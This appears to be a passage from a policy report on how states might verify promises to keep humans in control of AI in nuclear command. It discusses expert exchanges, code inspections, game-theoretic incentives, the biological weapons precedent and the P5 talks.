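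**Expert exchanges** are the easiest option but reveal the least about real systems. Kahl wants the two countries to share their principles and processes for testing military AI, but "not code". Unofficial groups already discuss the subject. Experts at a December 2024 roundtable reported by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, agreed that a human should always decide on nuclear use. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, wanted the Trump administration to move talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level. Those talks would help most if they included people who run warning centres, because they know which safeguards crews actually use.

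Software inspections would reveal the most, but they are the least likely to happen, because an inspector who could read a warning system's code could also learn how to fool it. A neutral body could read the code instead, but it would become a major target for spies. Inspectors could instead compare an installed program's digital fingerprint with an earlier one to see whether the program had changed. They would first need to know what the original program did, and they would have to trust the host country's computer to report the fingerprint correctly.

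All of these measures make it easier to check how a state sends a launch order than how it interprets a warning, because keys, switches and cables are physical, while most of the AI that commanders describe works on data and advice. Alert levels are among the easiest things to check, because refitting warheads to hundreds of missiles would take weeks and create a great deal of traffic that satellites could see. A promise not to launch on warning would be much harder to check if the missiles stayed armed, because the change would exist only in war plans and training.

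### Is an unverifiable promise worth having?

In the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, the political scientist Sheena Greitens asked Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, how much promises of human control mean when any use of AI in nuclear command is "really hard to verify".

The most persuasive answer is that states have their own reasons to keep such a promise. A leader who automates the launch decision gives up power and risks starting a nuclear war by accident. Hidden automation might reassure a country's own leaders, as with Perimeter, but it could not deter anyone. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a government might use automation to protect a conquest, but to do so it would have to announce the system and so break its promise openly.

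Suspicion could still weaken the promise. CNAS (2022) reported after conversations with retired Chinese military leaders that neither country trusted the other on AI safeguards in weapons. In an invented example, a country values both sides keeping people in control at 10. If it automates, it gets 6 whatever the rival does, because of the risk of accidents. If it keeps its promise while the rival secretly automates, it gets 0, because it fears that a faster enemy could destroy its forces on the ground. The country should keep the promise only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the rival will too.

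If the country has submarines that would survive an attack, so that keeping the promise alone is worth 7, it does better by keeping the promise even when it is certain that the rival is cheating. A country in this position can reasonably make an unverifiable promise. One with exposed missiles has more reason to worry about cheating, but it should also ask what copying the rival would achieve. Automating only retaliation does not help the rival destroy anyone's forces in a first strike. AI that finds mobile missiles or speeds up a disarming attack is more threatening, but a promise about launch decisions would not cover it.

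The history of biological weapons supports both sides of the argument. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, largely because it saw little military use for the weapons, and then joined a 1972 treaty that had no means of verification. The Soviet Union also joined but secretly built an enormous programme, and some of its officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States seems to have kept its promise out of self-interest.

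The Soviet case is a strong reason not to rely on a rival's word, but a promise of human control requires less trust than a disarmament treaty because no country has to destroy a weapon or weaken its defences in return. The greater danger is that leaders and the public might believe the promise had solved the problem and stop paying for submarines, independent sensors and training, which reduce the risk whether or not the rival cheats. In *From Geneva* (2026), Brookings similarly attributes the survival of its dialogue with Tsinghua to mutual interest rather than trust.

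### What the five nuclear-weapon states have agreed

The five nuclear-weapon states have met as a group since 2009 in what diplomats call the P5 process. Russia prefers talks among nuclear powers, and this group would be the obvious place for them. It has produced some general agreements, including a 2015 glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms and a January 2022 joint statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

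Their public results have been modest since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month. A collection of documents from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) records a working-level meeting in Geneva in July 2024 and a "candid discussion" of nuclear doctrines under China's chairmanship. The participants agreed that discussing doctrines was timely and could help prevent misunderstanding and miscalculation. Talks about doctrine matter for AI even if nobody mentions software. Russia could explain, for example, what kind of cyberattack on its warning system would meet its doctrine's condition for using nuclear weapons.

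There is no public sign that the five have made a joint promise about AI. In June 2026 Sun was still urging China and the United States to persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle that Xi and Biden had affirmed. Britain and France had already promised more, so Russia is the main government left to persuade. The Arms Control Association reported on 1 November 2026 that nuclear-weapon states were consulting while President Trump talked about denuclearisation, but it is unclear whether the consultations covered AI.
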